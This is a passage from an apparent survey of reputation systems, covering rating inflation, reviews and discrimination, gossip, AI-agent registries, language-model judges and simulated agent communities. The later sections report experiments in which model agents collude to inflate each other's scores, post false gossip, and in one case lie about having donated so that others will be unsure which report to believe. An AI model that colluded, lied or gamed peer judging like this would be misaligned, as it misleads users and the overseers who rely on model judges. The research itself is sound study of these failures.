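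Filippas and colleagues explain the trend as self-reinforcing. A bad rating hurts the worker, so employers who feel guilty or fear a quarrel give a better one. As low ratings become rare, four stars starts to look bad and does more damage, which makes the next employer reluctant to give four. The standard for an acceptable rating can therefore spread without anyone copying an opinion of a particular worker, and an employer who keeps to the old standard harms whoever works for them.

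The site then began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that hid who had given each one. Private scores began to rise immediately, though the tone of written comments changed little. Workers couldn't tell who had given them a low score, so employers were most likely trying to protect the workers' prospects rather than avoid blame. The site made the change for everyone rather than for a random group, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Airbnb.

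Near-uniform scores still contain some information. The published breakdown implies that about 5% of ratings in the top bracket, from 4.75 to 5 stars, came from employers who privately wouldn't rehire the worker, compared with 15% of all ratings. But when disappointed employers still give five stars, it takes more ratings to tell two workers apart. Suppose one worker disappoints 5% of employers and another disappoints 20%. If every disappointed employer gives fewer than five stars, each worker needs about 37 ratings for the gap between their ratings to be twice its standard error. If a quarter of disappointed employers give five stars anyway, which is close to the rate on this site, each worker needs about 52. If two-thirds do, each needs about 126, and few newcomers have that many.

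The ceiling hides differences among good workers too, since a delighted employer can't give more than five stars. Ratings from different years also stop being comparable. A worker who averaged 4.5 stars in 2008 may have been better than one who averages 4.8 now, so pooling old and new ratings penalises workers who started early.

### Reviews and racial discrimination

Before a first review, people judge strangers by whatever they can see. Cui, Li and Zhang summarise four experiments on Airbnb in a research brief for the Cato Institute. They cite earlier findings that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with African American–sounding names than otherwise identical guests with white-sounding names. In their own experiments, they sent hosts requests from invented guests and varied both the names and the reviews:

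| Guest's profile | Acceptance, white-sounding names | Acceptance, African American–sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 47.9% | 28.8% |
| One positive review | 56.2% | 58.1% |

A single review eliminated the gap. A review that wasn't positive also left a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even a blank review reduced it significantly. Guests' own assurances that they were tidy and friendly didn't work, leaving a gap of 12.8 percentage points.

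The blank review is the most revealing result because it didn't describe the guest's conduct. It showed only that another host had accepted the guest and could have posted a complaint. This suggests that inflated ratings, even if they fail to separate good guests from mediocre ones, can still reassure hosts about people who would otherwise face prejudice.

But guests need to be accepted before they can earn a review. If hosts decide independently at the rates in the first row, a guest with a white-sounding name needs 2.1 requests on average to get a first booking, and a guest with an African American–sounding name needs 3.5. After five requests, 4% of the first group and 18% of the second would still have no booking, and some would presumably give up. Stereotypes in simulations can last for the same reason. The site's ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because guests whom every host refuses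 have no ratings.

The experiments also don't show whether real reviews are free of prejudice. The researchers arranged the reviews themselves, and in the first experiment the same host wrote all of them. If hosts rated Black guests more harshly for the same behaviour, later hosts would read those ratings as evidence about the guests. A reputation system could then reduce discrimination against newcomers while passing on a milder form of it to everyone else.

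### Ten days of gossip

Most opinions about other people never reach a website. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021) collected 5,284 reports of gossip from 309 people in the Netherlands. Participants received four text messages a day for ten days, asking about the last time they had shared or received information about someone absent.

About 36% of the gossip was negative, 33% positive and 32% neutral, a far more even mix than on eBay. One reason may be that people can choose who they gossip with. Participants were closer to the person they gossiped with than to the target. When the gossip was about someone breaking a social rule, the person they gossiped with was also less close to the target than usual. This fits Takács and colleagues' suggestion that a target's friends hear a kinder selection of reports than strangers do.

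Receivers were rarely sceptical. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), they rated the gossip 6.37 on average, and 63% of it as definitely true. They believed it slightly less if the sender's interests conflicted with the target's or with their own. Hearing the same thing again, or from more people, made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that people avoid double counting, because belief was already so close to the top of the scale that it had little room to rise. People can also double count a story by giving it more weight in their opinion of the target, without becoming any surer that it is true.

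To measure changes in opinion, the researchers first asked participants how much they valued their relationships with the 15 people they saw most. In 335 later reports, participants had received gossip about one of these people that was relevant to trustworthiness. The more trustworthy the gossip made the target seem, the more the receiver valued the relationship afterwards, after adjusting for the first rating. Dores Cruz and colleagues call this association large. They also found a large association between how trustworthy the target seemed from the gossip and how willing the receiver was to help. The change in how receivers valued the relationship accounted for part of this second association, amounting to 0.12 points of willingness to help for each extra point of trustworthiness, both on seven-point scales.

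The researchers acknowledge that the study can't establish that gossip caused these changes. A participant who heard that a colleague was unreliable might already have been let down by that colleague. Nobody checked whether the gossip was true, either. Participants said that about three-quarters of it came from first-hand experience. If they are right, most everyday gossip has been retold far fewer times than information in the long chains of copying in Kawakatsu's model, so it has had less opportunity to pick up errors.

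### Registries for AI agents

AI agents now have public reputation records too, though they contain little so far. The best-documented standard, ERC-8004, sets up three registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes one registry that gives each agent an identity, one that collects feedback from its clients, and one for independent checks of its work. The feedback registry stores a compact rating on the blockchain, with more detailed evidence in files kept elsewhere.

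A blockchain can prove which address posted a rating, but not that the rating is honest or that a hundred addresses belong to a hundred different people. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire an agent along with a good record that someone else earned. The registry of independent checks could help, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves out that registry because it contained so little.

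Most registered agents have no history to judge. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, counted about 34,000 agents and found that 95% had no clients. By the start of December 2026, ASPERN, a company that tracks agents on blockchains, had read 911,582 agent ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, an average of about 31,000 each. Of the 236,802 agents with any ratings, 92% had only one rater, too few for a majority filter or a comparison of tastes to be of much use.

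Other designs collect ratings of the things agents use. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up a data source or tool before using it and afterwards submit a rating with evidence. Cairn combines the ratings using a version of the beta formula that gives old reports less weight. Chard tested the design against simulated lying and collusion, and with working agents. But agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their reports may not be independent.

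### Influence or shared experience

When two people give a seller the same rating, one may have influenced the other, or both may have received the same service. Records of the ratings alone often can't distinguish these explanations. Imagine two markets in which each seller has two ratings, either good or bad:

- In the first market, half the sellers please 90% of buyers and the other half please 10%. Buyers never see each other's ratings.
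- In the second, every seller pleases half of all buyers. The second buyer copies the first buyer's rating 64% of the time and otherwise judges independently.

In both markets, 41% of sellers have two good ratings, 41% have two bad ones and 18% have one of each. But after two good ratings, the next buyer has an 89% chance of being pleased in the first market and only 50% in the second. Collecting data on more sellers wouldn't help tell the markets apart, because the proportions would stay the same.

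Hiding the first rating from some buyers at random would distinguish the two markets. Those buyers would still agree with the first buyer 82% of the time in the first market, but only 50% of the time in the second. Muchnik and his colleagues used the same logic when they planted random votes on a news site. Without an experiment, the order of events can help, as it did on eBay, where sellers' negative ratings quickly followed buyers' complaints.

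On Epinions, it is hard to separate users' shared tastes from the site's influence on what they read. Co-citation may have worked because people who trust the same reviewers have similar tastes. But the site also used Ana's trusted reviewers, and the people they trusted, to choose which reviews to show her. If she later marked Carla as trusted, she may have liked Carla's reviews on their merits, or she may have read them only because Ben already trusted Carla.

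## Tests in which language models rate one another

Researchers can easily test how other opinions affect a language model's judgment by asking it to judge the same answer twice, once with those opinions attached and once without. The same experiment in a marketplace would require hiding ratings from half the buyers, which few marketplaces would allow.

Developers use models to judge other models on a large scale because human annotators are slow and expensive. These *language-model judges* grade test answers, filter training data, supply reward signals for training and monitor deployed systems (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). When a developer pools several judges' scores, each judge acts as a recommender, the model being scored is the target, and the pooled score is the target's reputation.

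### EigenBench

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, rank models by how well their answers fit a written set of values, called a constitution. Nobody supplies correct answers. The method has five steps:

1. Two models answer the same question, usually one taken from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They don't know that anyone will judge their answers.
2. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each answer separately, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It doesn't know who wrote them. It also judges the pair in the opposite order, and if its preference flips, both verdicts count as ties.
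3. A statistical model fits a list of numbers to each model's answers, called its *disposition*, and another to each judge, called its *lens*.
4. These numbers give the probability that a judge would choose a given model's answer as the best of all. That probability is the judge's trust in the model.
5. EigenTrust turns the table of trust into one score per model, giving more weight to judges whose own answers other judges rate highly.

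The third step accounts for differences in taste between judges. If the list u is a judge's lens and the list v is a model's disposition, the model's strength for that judge is e^(u·v), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. Ignoring ties, the judge prefers one model to another with a probability equal to the first model's share of their combined strength. Suppose the two entries stand for warmth and candour, and that model A has the disposition (1, 0) and model B has (0, 1). For a judge with the lens (1, 0.5), the strengths are 2.72 and 1.65, so it prefers A 62% of the time. A judge with the lens (0.5, 1) prefers A 38% of the time. In practice the entries are unnamed numbers fitted to the verdicts.

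EigenBench therefore estimates each judge's preferences, as SARC does, but then combines the judges' ratings into a global score. A user who agrees with one judge would do better to read that judge's row of the table.

Chang and colleagues tested eight models, using about 30,000 comparisons for each of three constitutions. On kindness, the order from highest to lowest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, GPT 4.1, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini scored 1551 and Llama 1435, on a scale where 1500 is roughly average. Kimi came first on deep ecology and last on conservatism, while Grok did the reverse.

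When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged in the roles of 20 historical figures, the lenses lined up from secular figures, such as Feynman and Lenin, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis, although all 20 were given the same kindness constitution. The order of the answers also influenced some small models' choices. Without the separate comments in the second step, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 40% of pairs, and GPT 4.1 Nano chose whichever came first in 42%. The comments reduced these rates to 26% and 24%.

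### Shared values or a shared bias

Weighting judges by their own scores makes sense only if models that behave well also judge well. Chang and colleagues call this a key premise and doubt that it holds for every trait. They suggest that kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but that plainspoken models may not be better judges of plain speech.

The weighting has a limited effect. Judging by the kindness scores, Gemini had about 17% of the total influence and Llama about 9%, compared with 12.5% each under equal weights. Across all eight models, EigenTrust moved only about a tenth of the weight from lower-scoring judges to higher-scoring ones. The result must be close to a plain average, so a bias that most judges share would survive under either method.

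Suppose half the models write gushing answers, half write plain ones, and all are equally kind. When the models judge one another, the gushing ones give 70% of their trust to gushing models, while the plain ones split theirs evenly. With equal weights, gushing models get 60% of the trust. Under EigenTrust their share, g, satisfies g = 0.7g + 0.5(1 − g), which gives 62.5%. Their fair share is 50%, so the verdicts add 10 percentage points of error and the weighting adds another 2.5. The table of trust would look the same if gushing answers were kinder, so only evidence from outside the table can distinguish a shared value from a shared bias.

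Chang and colleagues asked seven people, including some of the researchers, to judge the same eight models on kindness. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in how the judges divided their trust, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and a model. They conclude that models approximate human judgments about as closely as humans approximate each other's.

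The printed formula for the human figure includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros the figure would be about 0.37, so the models would be closer to people than people are to one another. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each person supplied only about 400 verdicts, roughly a tenth as many as each model, so the distances between people are noisier. The human lenses also pointed in such different directions that their average showed almost no preference. A judge that rated every model equally might therefore have done well on this test, and would have been a useful baseline.

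A second check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking was only 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the ranking by accuracy. Peer judgments can evidently track accuracy when judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one, but judging kindness and being kind may not be related in this way. Two Qwen 3 models took the top two places in the peer ranking, although they ranked second and fourth on accuracy. Related models that make the same mistakes would accept each other's wrong answers, which could explain this result, but a single pair could easily be chance.

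In the robustness tests, rewording the constitution made little difference. Five models each wrote a version for conservatism, and scores varied by a standard deviation of at most 16 points, with no apparent advantage for the model that wrote the text. Changing the questions had a larger effect. In a group of five models, GPT 4.1 fell from third place on kindness to last when the questions came from a collection of chatbot conversations instead of AskReddit.

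Chang and colleagues also told up to five copies of GPT 4.1 Mini to collude by using the word "plebeian" in their answers and favouring any answer that contained it. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the three honest participants kept about the same scores relative to one another. The colluders often failed to favour their own side, and the researchers expect more obedient colluders to dominate once they are a majority. One possible defence is to reserve a fixed share of the trust for human judges, who would then act like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

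### Names, positions and generous judges

EigenBench always hides who wrote an answer, so it can't measure what a name is worth. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and score every answer from 1 to 10. Each model's score is the average from its 11 peers. The judging took place under three conditions:

| Condition | Order of answers | Models' names |
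|---|---|---|
| Reference | Random | Hidden |
| Names shown | Random | Visible |
| Fixed order | The same every time | Hidden |

Showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In the fixed order, the model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than in the reference condition, while the largest drop for any later position was 0.16 points. Because this was the same model every time, the result doesn't show that other models would gain as much from going first.

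Some judges were much more generous than others, and the generous ones tended to receive lower scores themselves. The correlation was −0.69 across the 12 models, which Margalit and colleagues rightly treat as descriptive. Part of it follows from how the scores are averaged. If one judge marks two points lower than the rest, every other model's average drops by 2/11, or about 0.18 points, but the harsh judge's own average doesn't change because self-ratings don't count. Correcting for generosity barely changed the ranking. The top five stayed in order, and no model moved more than two places.

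How the scores were combined made a bigger difference. Margalit and colleagues also computed Elo ratings, which depend only on which model scored higher on each question, and their rank correlation with the average scores was 0.755. Suppose one model scores 9 on eight questions and 1 on two, while another scores 8 on all ten. The first wins 80% of the comparisons but has the lower average, 7.4 against 8. Neither ranking is wrong, but a buyer who wants to avoid very bad answers should prefer the average. Elo ratings can also change with the order in which the program processes the comparisons.

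On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, peer scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy across the models, compared with 0.54 for self-ratings. Peer scores were less reliable for individual answers to the models' own questions, where they had a correlation of 0.52 with the scores of one human annotator, who was one of the researchers. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise in individual scores, so a judge can rank models well even if its scores for particular answers are unreliable.

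### Why a self–peer gap doesn't prove self-preference

Most of the 12 models rated their own answers higher than their peers did, though several had gaps near zero or negative. Favouritism is one explanation. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 9 and its peers give them 8. The extra point could also arise in other ways:

- The model may be a generous judge that gives everybody an extra point.
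- It may value brevity, write brief answers and reward brief answers from anyone. That is subjectivity, with the same taste showing up in both roles.
- It may believe something false, say so in its answer and then mark the answer correct. It would have accepted the same mistake from another model.

Even when names are hidden, a model may recognise its own style. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much recognition, taste and severity each contribute to the gap they found.

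Comparing the scores a judge gives itself with those it gives others has a different flaw, because the judge's answers may really be better, as both *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) point out. To correct for this, *Beyond the Surface* subtracts a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the answer's true quality, from the judge's score for its own answer. The result can still include a general tendency to score generously. If a judge scores its own answers 1.0 point above gold and other models' answers 0.8 above, only 0.2 points could be favouritism, and even that difference might reflect the judge's taste.

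These effects have less opportunity to occur when the judge is given the correct answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports relatively little self-preference when Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers in such a question-answering task.

### Judges who can see the discussion

In EigenBench and Agents-as-Peers, judges never see one another's verdicts. EigenTrust repeatedly recalculates how much trust each judge receives, but the judges don't revise their verdicts in response. These tests can therefore show how biased verdicts affect a pooled score, but not how a bias spreads from one judge to the next.

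*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) is an audit that adds a single step of transmission. A model answered a question, read comments from six named people, and answered again. The comments were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split. Judges then rated the final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once without seeing the comments and once with them. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic difference came from the judge.

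The comments changed the answers themselves. On TruthfulQA, the average estimated probability that an answer endorsed a particular false claim was 14% with no comments, 9% after six correct comments and 33% after six wrong ones. Wrong comments raised this probability to 40% when one of the six commenters had a title such as "team leader", and to 26% when none of them had a title.

The effect on judges is a number, γ, which is positive if correct comments raise a judge's ratings and wrong comments lower them. It is measured in log-odds, so the last two columns below convert it into the chance of a rating of 4 or 5 for an answer that would have a 50% chance without the comments:

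| Judge (TruthfulQA) | γ | All comments correct | All comments wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | 65% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | 46% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | 42% | 58% |

The two GPT figures come from separate calculations, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the rest. The statistical model also assumes that correct and wrong comments have equal and opposite effects, so it wouldn't detect a judge that became stricter whenever it was shown any discussion.

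A judge can have a negative γ even if it trusts the commenters. After six wrong comments, many of the answers repeat the false claim. A judge that believed the comments would rate those answers higher, which pushes γ down, and rate answers that don't repeat the claim lower, which pushes γ up. Guerra and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of answer, and they warn against reading γ as a measure of whether a judge follows the crowd.

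Favouritism towards related models doesn't explain the pattern. Guerra and colleagues excluded ratings in which the judge and the answering model came from the same family, and repeated the analysis. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 combinations of judge and test. Llama's figure on TruthfulQA went from −0.24 to −0.40, and Mistral's went from +0.64 to +0.61.

These biases vary with the subject, so a buyer can't correct for them by assuming that a recommender always leans the same way. Qwen showed almost no effect on TruthfulQA but a strong positive one, +0.46, on a set of science questions. The average γ of the four open-weight judges on TruthfulQA is only about 0.02 because their biases nearly cancel, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the comments had no effect. The average on the science questions is about 0.13 because the biases don't cancel there.

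The judges were unreliable even without the comments. The four open-weight judges, all small models, agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.235 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 in 73% of cases, compared with 98% when they were also given the right answer.

### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Adding judges to a panel helps only to the extent that they make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

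A judge without the correct answers marks an answer as correct when it matches its own, so shared mistakes distort reputations predictably. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model answers only 60 of those 80 correctly, and a stronger model answers all 80 plus ten more. Suppose also that when the judge and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge then marks 12 of the weaker model's mistakes as correct and scores it 72 instead of 60. It marks the stronger model's ten extra correct answers as wrong and six of its mistakes as correct, and scores it 86 instead of 90. The gap between their scores shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

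Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of language models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the judges' votes better hardly helped, even when the method could use the correct answers to set the weights.

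Some of these shared errors may come from a shared standard. In about half the mistakes on the 51 items, models called two sentences contradictory when most people didn't, which could mean that models read more strictly than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. It lists literal reading, unstated conventions, similar training and reluctance to award top marks as possible causes, but its data don't show which are responsible. For a user who wants the human standard, the cause doesn't change the score, but it does affect the remedy. Clearer instructions might correct a misunderstood convention, while correcting a false belief would require better evidence.

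In DeGroot's model, agents' errors become correlated because the agents talk to each other. These judges' errors were correlated even though the judges had never exchanged a message, so a network built from them would start with correlated errors, and discussion could increase the correlation.

There is only weak evidence that choosing judges from different developers prevents shared errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. Gorbett and colleagues studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models across families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.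 With a second method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The reason is that even independent judges are sometimes wrong together. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, then

chance that both accept it = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.20, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this chance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and reducing p to 0.15 lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate second judge can therefore lower the chance more than a more independent one.

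More accurate judges also tend to be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

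Mixing strong and weak judges therefore produced the most independent panel, but not always the most accurate one. On the general benchmark, the three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a mixed panel of 11 reached 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons, the three leading models averaged only 71% individually and the small models 65%. There the mixed panel reached 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the panel of three.

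Majority voting can also reject a correct answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions about Colombian law. The majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. Giving confident models more weight would not necessarily help. In a small check on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

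## Simulated communities of AI agents that share opinions

In simulated communities, agents read what others say about a target, decide how to treat it, and then report what happened, whereas most of the language-model judges in the previous section never saw one another's verdicts. A mistaken opinion can therefore affect behaviour and later opinions, as in Kawakatsu's gossip model. Unlike the agents in that model, language-model agents write their own messages and decide how much to believe a report.

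### Gossip among agents who never meet again

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a donation game played by nine language-model agents under a system called ALIGN. In each round, a donor could pay 1 unit to give a recipient 5, or refuse. Each pair met only once, so no agent could return a favour directly. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical.

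The researchers ran the game on eight models without gossip and with it. In a third version, donors could also post reports about themselves, true or false. The table shows how often donors gave:

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip plus donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat mode) | 0% | 94% | 73% |
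| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% |

Six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip, and cooperation with gossip ranged from 60% to 100%. Each figure averages only five runs of 36 decisions. The standard errors for Qwen3 and Gemini with gossip are over 20 percentage points, which implies that agents cooperated almost throughout in some runs and hardly at all in others. In a second game, where both partners chose at the same time whether to help, cooperation with gossip ranged from 17% to 100%.

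In theory, gossip can sustain giving if agents place enough weight on future rewards. A donor gives up 1 unit now and may receive 5 in its next turn as recipient. If a unit next turn is worth γ units today, giving is worthwhile when 5γ is at least 1, or γ is at least 0.2. The game used a γ of 0.99, and Zhu and colleagues also tried 0.1 and 0.5. DeepSeek in reasoning mode never gave at 0.1 and gave 80% of the time at 0.5. GPT-4o Mini gave every time at both values, so the incentives had little to do with its giving.

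Some of the effect may come from donors knowing that gossip will follow, whatever it contains. The instructions told them either that everyone would see a permanent message about their decision or that nobody would hear of it. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the four reasoning models gave at most 2% of the time, even though recipients could still gossip. The content also mattered. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, LLaMA's cooperation fell to 10% and Gemini's to 26%.

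ALIGN also had a version with six buyers and six sellers, in which sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, buyers' reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o Mini, the share rose only from 0% to 13%, and the agents' average earnings hardly changed.

### False reports and colluders

The agents sometimes posted false gossip without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen3 agent condemned a donor that had given. In the theoretical analysis, recipients have nothing to gain from lying, because their future earnings depend on their own record as donors. That makes honesty easier than in the Budapest experiment, where students' pay depended on how their reputations compared with their rivals'.

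To test deliberate lying, Zhu and colleagues added two colluders who always refused to give, praised each other and defamed the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The researchers attribute this to the agents checking public reports against their own experience.

An agent could use its experience of a partner to judge recommenders, but not to deal with that partner again, since no pair met twice. If one colluder had refused to help it, the agent could tell that the other colluder's praise for the first was false. This works like a track-record filter, except that the agents have to think of it themselves. The test compares earnings, so it doesn't show how accurate the agents' opinions were or how much the slander harmed its victims.

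These colluders were also fairly easy to catch, because their behavior contradicted their praise. A recommender who cooperates normally but always marks newcomers down would arouse less suspicion. ALIGN didn't vary honest bias separately from lying, or give agents different standards, so its results provide little evidence about the effects of either.

Letting donors report on themselves reduced cooperation more than the study's summary suggests. The study concludes that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models, but cooperation fell to 22% or less in three of the eight. One Qwen3 donor refused to give but claimed it had given, reasoning that later agents would be unsure which of the two conflicting reports to believe. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at spotting such lies or at telling them.

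### Direct evidence and referral trust

Gossip made much less difference in RepuNet, which Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty agents, all running GPT-4o mini, kept a written opinion and a score from −1 to 1 for each agent they knew about. They updated these after dealings and gossip, and could then drop partners they thought badly of. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and measured cooperation over the last five rounds of three games:

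| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, removing gossip lowered the results by only two to four percentage points, which is within the variation between the five runs. RepuNet's agents could meet the same partners again, so direct evidence was often enough. ALIGN's agents learned about their next partner only from others. Some of RepuNet's agents were also initially instructed to put the group first, whereas ALIGN's were all self-interested.

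RepuNet's gossip may also have been less informative. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was positive, and the agents mentioned most often had the best reputations. The everyday gossip in the Dutch diary study was much more mixed. As on eBay, listeners learn little about whom to avoid if criticism is rare.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, a system in which agents work together on tasks such as exam questions. Each agent keeps three beta scores for every peer. The first rates the quality of the peer's work, based on direct evidence. The second rates how far to trust the peer's reports about other agents (its referral trust), which EigenTrust merges with the first. The third is an overall score that combines direct evidence with other agents' reports, giving the reports less weight.

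Referral trust depends on a deviation test. The agent takes the gap between a witness's score for a peer and its own overall score, and divides it by the combined standard deviation of the two. If the result is too large, the witness loses referral trust. (As printed, the rule for accepting witnesses is back to front, because the score it requires to be high is one that rises with each failed test.)

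This test allows larger differences in score when there is less evidence. Suppose an agent has had two good dealings with a peer and a witness has had two bad ones. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 1.8 standard deviations. If the agent has instead had eight good dealings and two bad, and the witness the reverse, the scores are the same but the gap is 2.9 standard deviations. With a cut-off of 2, the witness would pass in the first case and fail in the second. Two honest agents with different standards could therefore trust each other at first and lose that trust as they gain experience, though RAPS slows this by giving old evidence less weight.

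Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, after adding agents with instructions to give misleading reasoning:

| Truthful agents | Adversarial agents | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

The system still worked when most agents were dishonest, probably because each agent used a language model to check the answers it received. Checking answers to exam questions is easier than checking a seller's honesty, and the checker may have the same biases as other language-model judges. The test also removed the whole reputation mechanism at once, so it doesn't show how much the witnesses' reports contributed.

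### A preference that emerges in groups

A group can develop a bias even if nobody lies and no agent seems biased when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. Both agents in a pair picked a letter as a "name", and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games but didn't know they belonged to a group. Each group still settled on a single letter, and some letters won much more often than others.

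The researchers traced the cause in a version with two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first games with no memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. Both patterns were the same for Q and M, and M's share in the second game was still about half, at 48.7%.

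Agents began to favor M in the third game, when they could first have a mixed history. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match both times went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the reverse history went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, M's share rose to 56%. Agents then met M more often, matched on it more often and repeated it, until everyone used it.

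Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing agents in isolation can miss such a bias. This is true of tests that look only at first choices, but each agent shows the uneven response to mixed histories on its own, so a tester could find it by giving a single agent a range of invented histories.

The strength of the preference also affected how large a share of the group had to be stubborn agents to overturn an established letter. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their less preferred letter abandoned it even without stubborn agents.

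Choosing names in this task differs from judging trust. Neither letter is correct, and agents earn points only by agreeing, whereas a buyer gains nothing from agreeing with others on a false opinion of a seller. Indirect reciprocity is a closer parallel because donors benefit from judging people as others do. If a model gave more weight to criticism than to praise in a mixed record, a community of its copies might come to condemn targets that each copy would have judged neutrally at first, although the experiment doesn't test this.

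### How far opinions should travel

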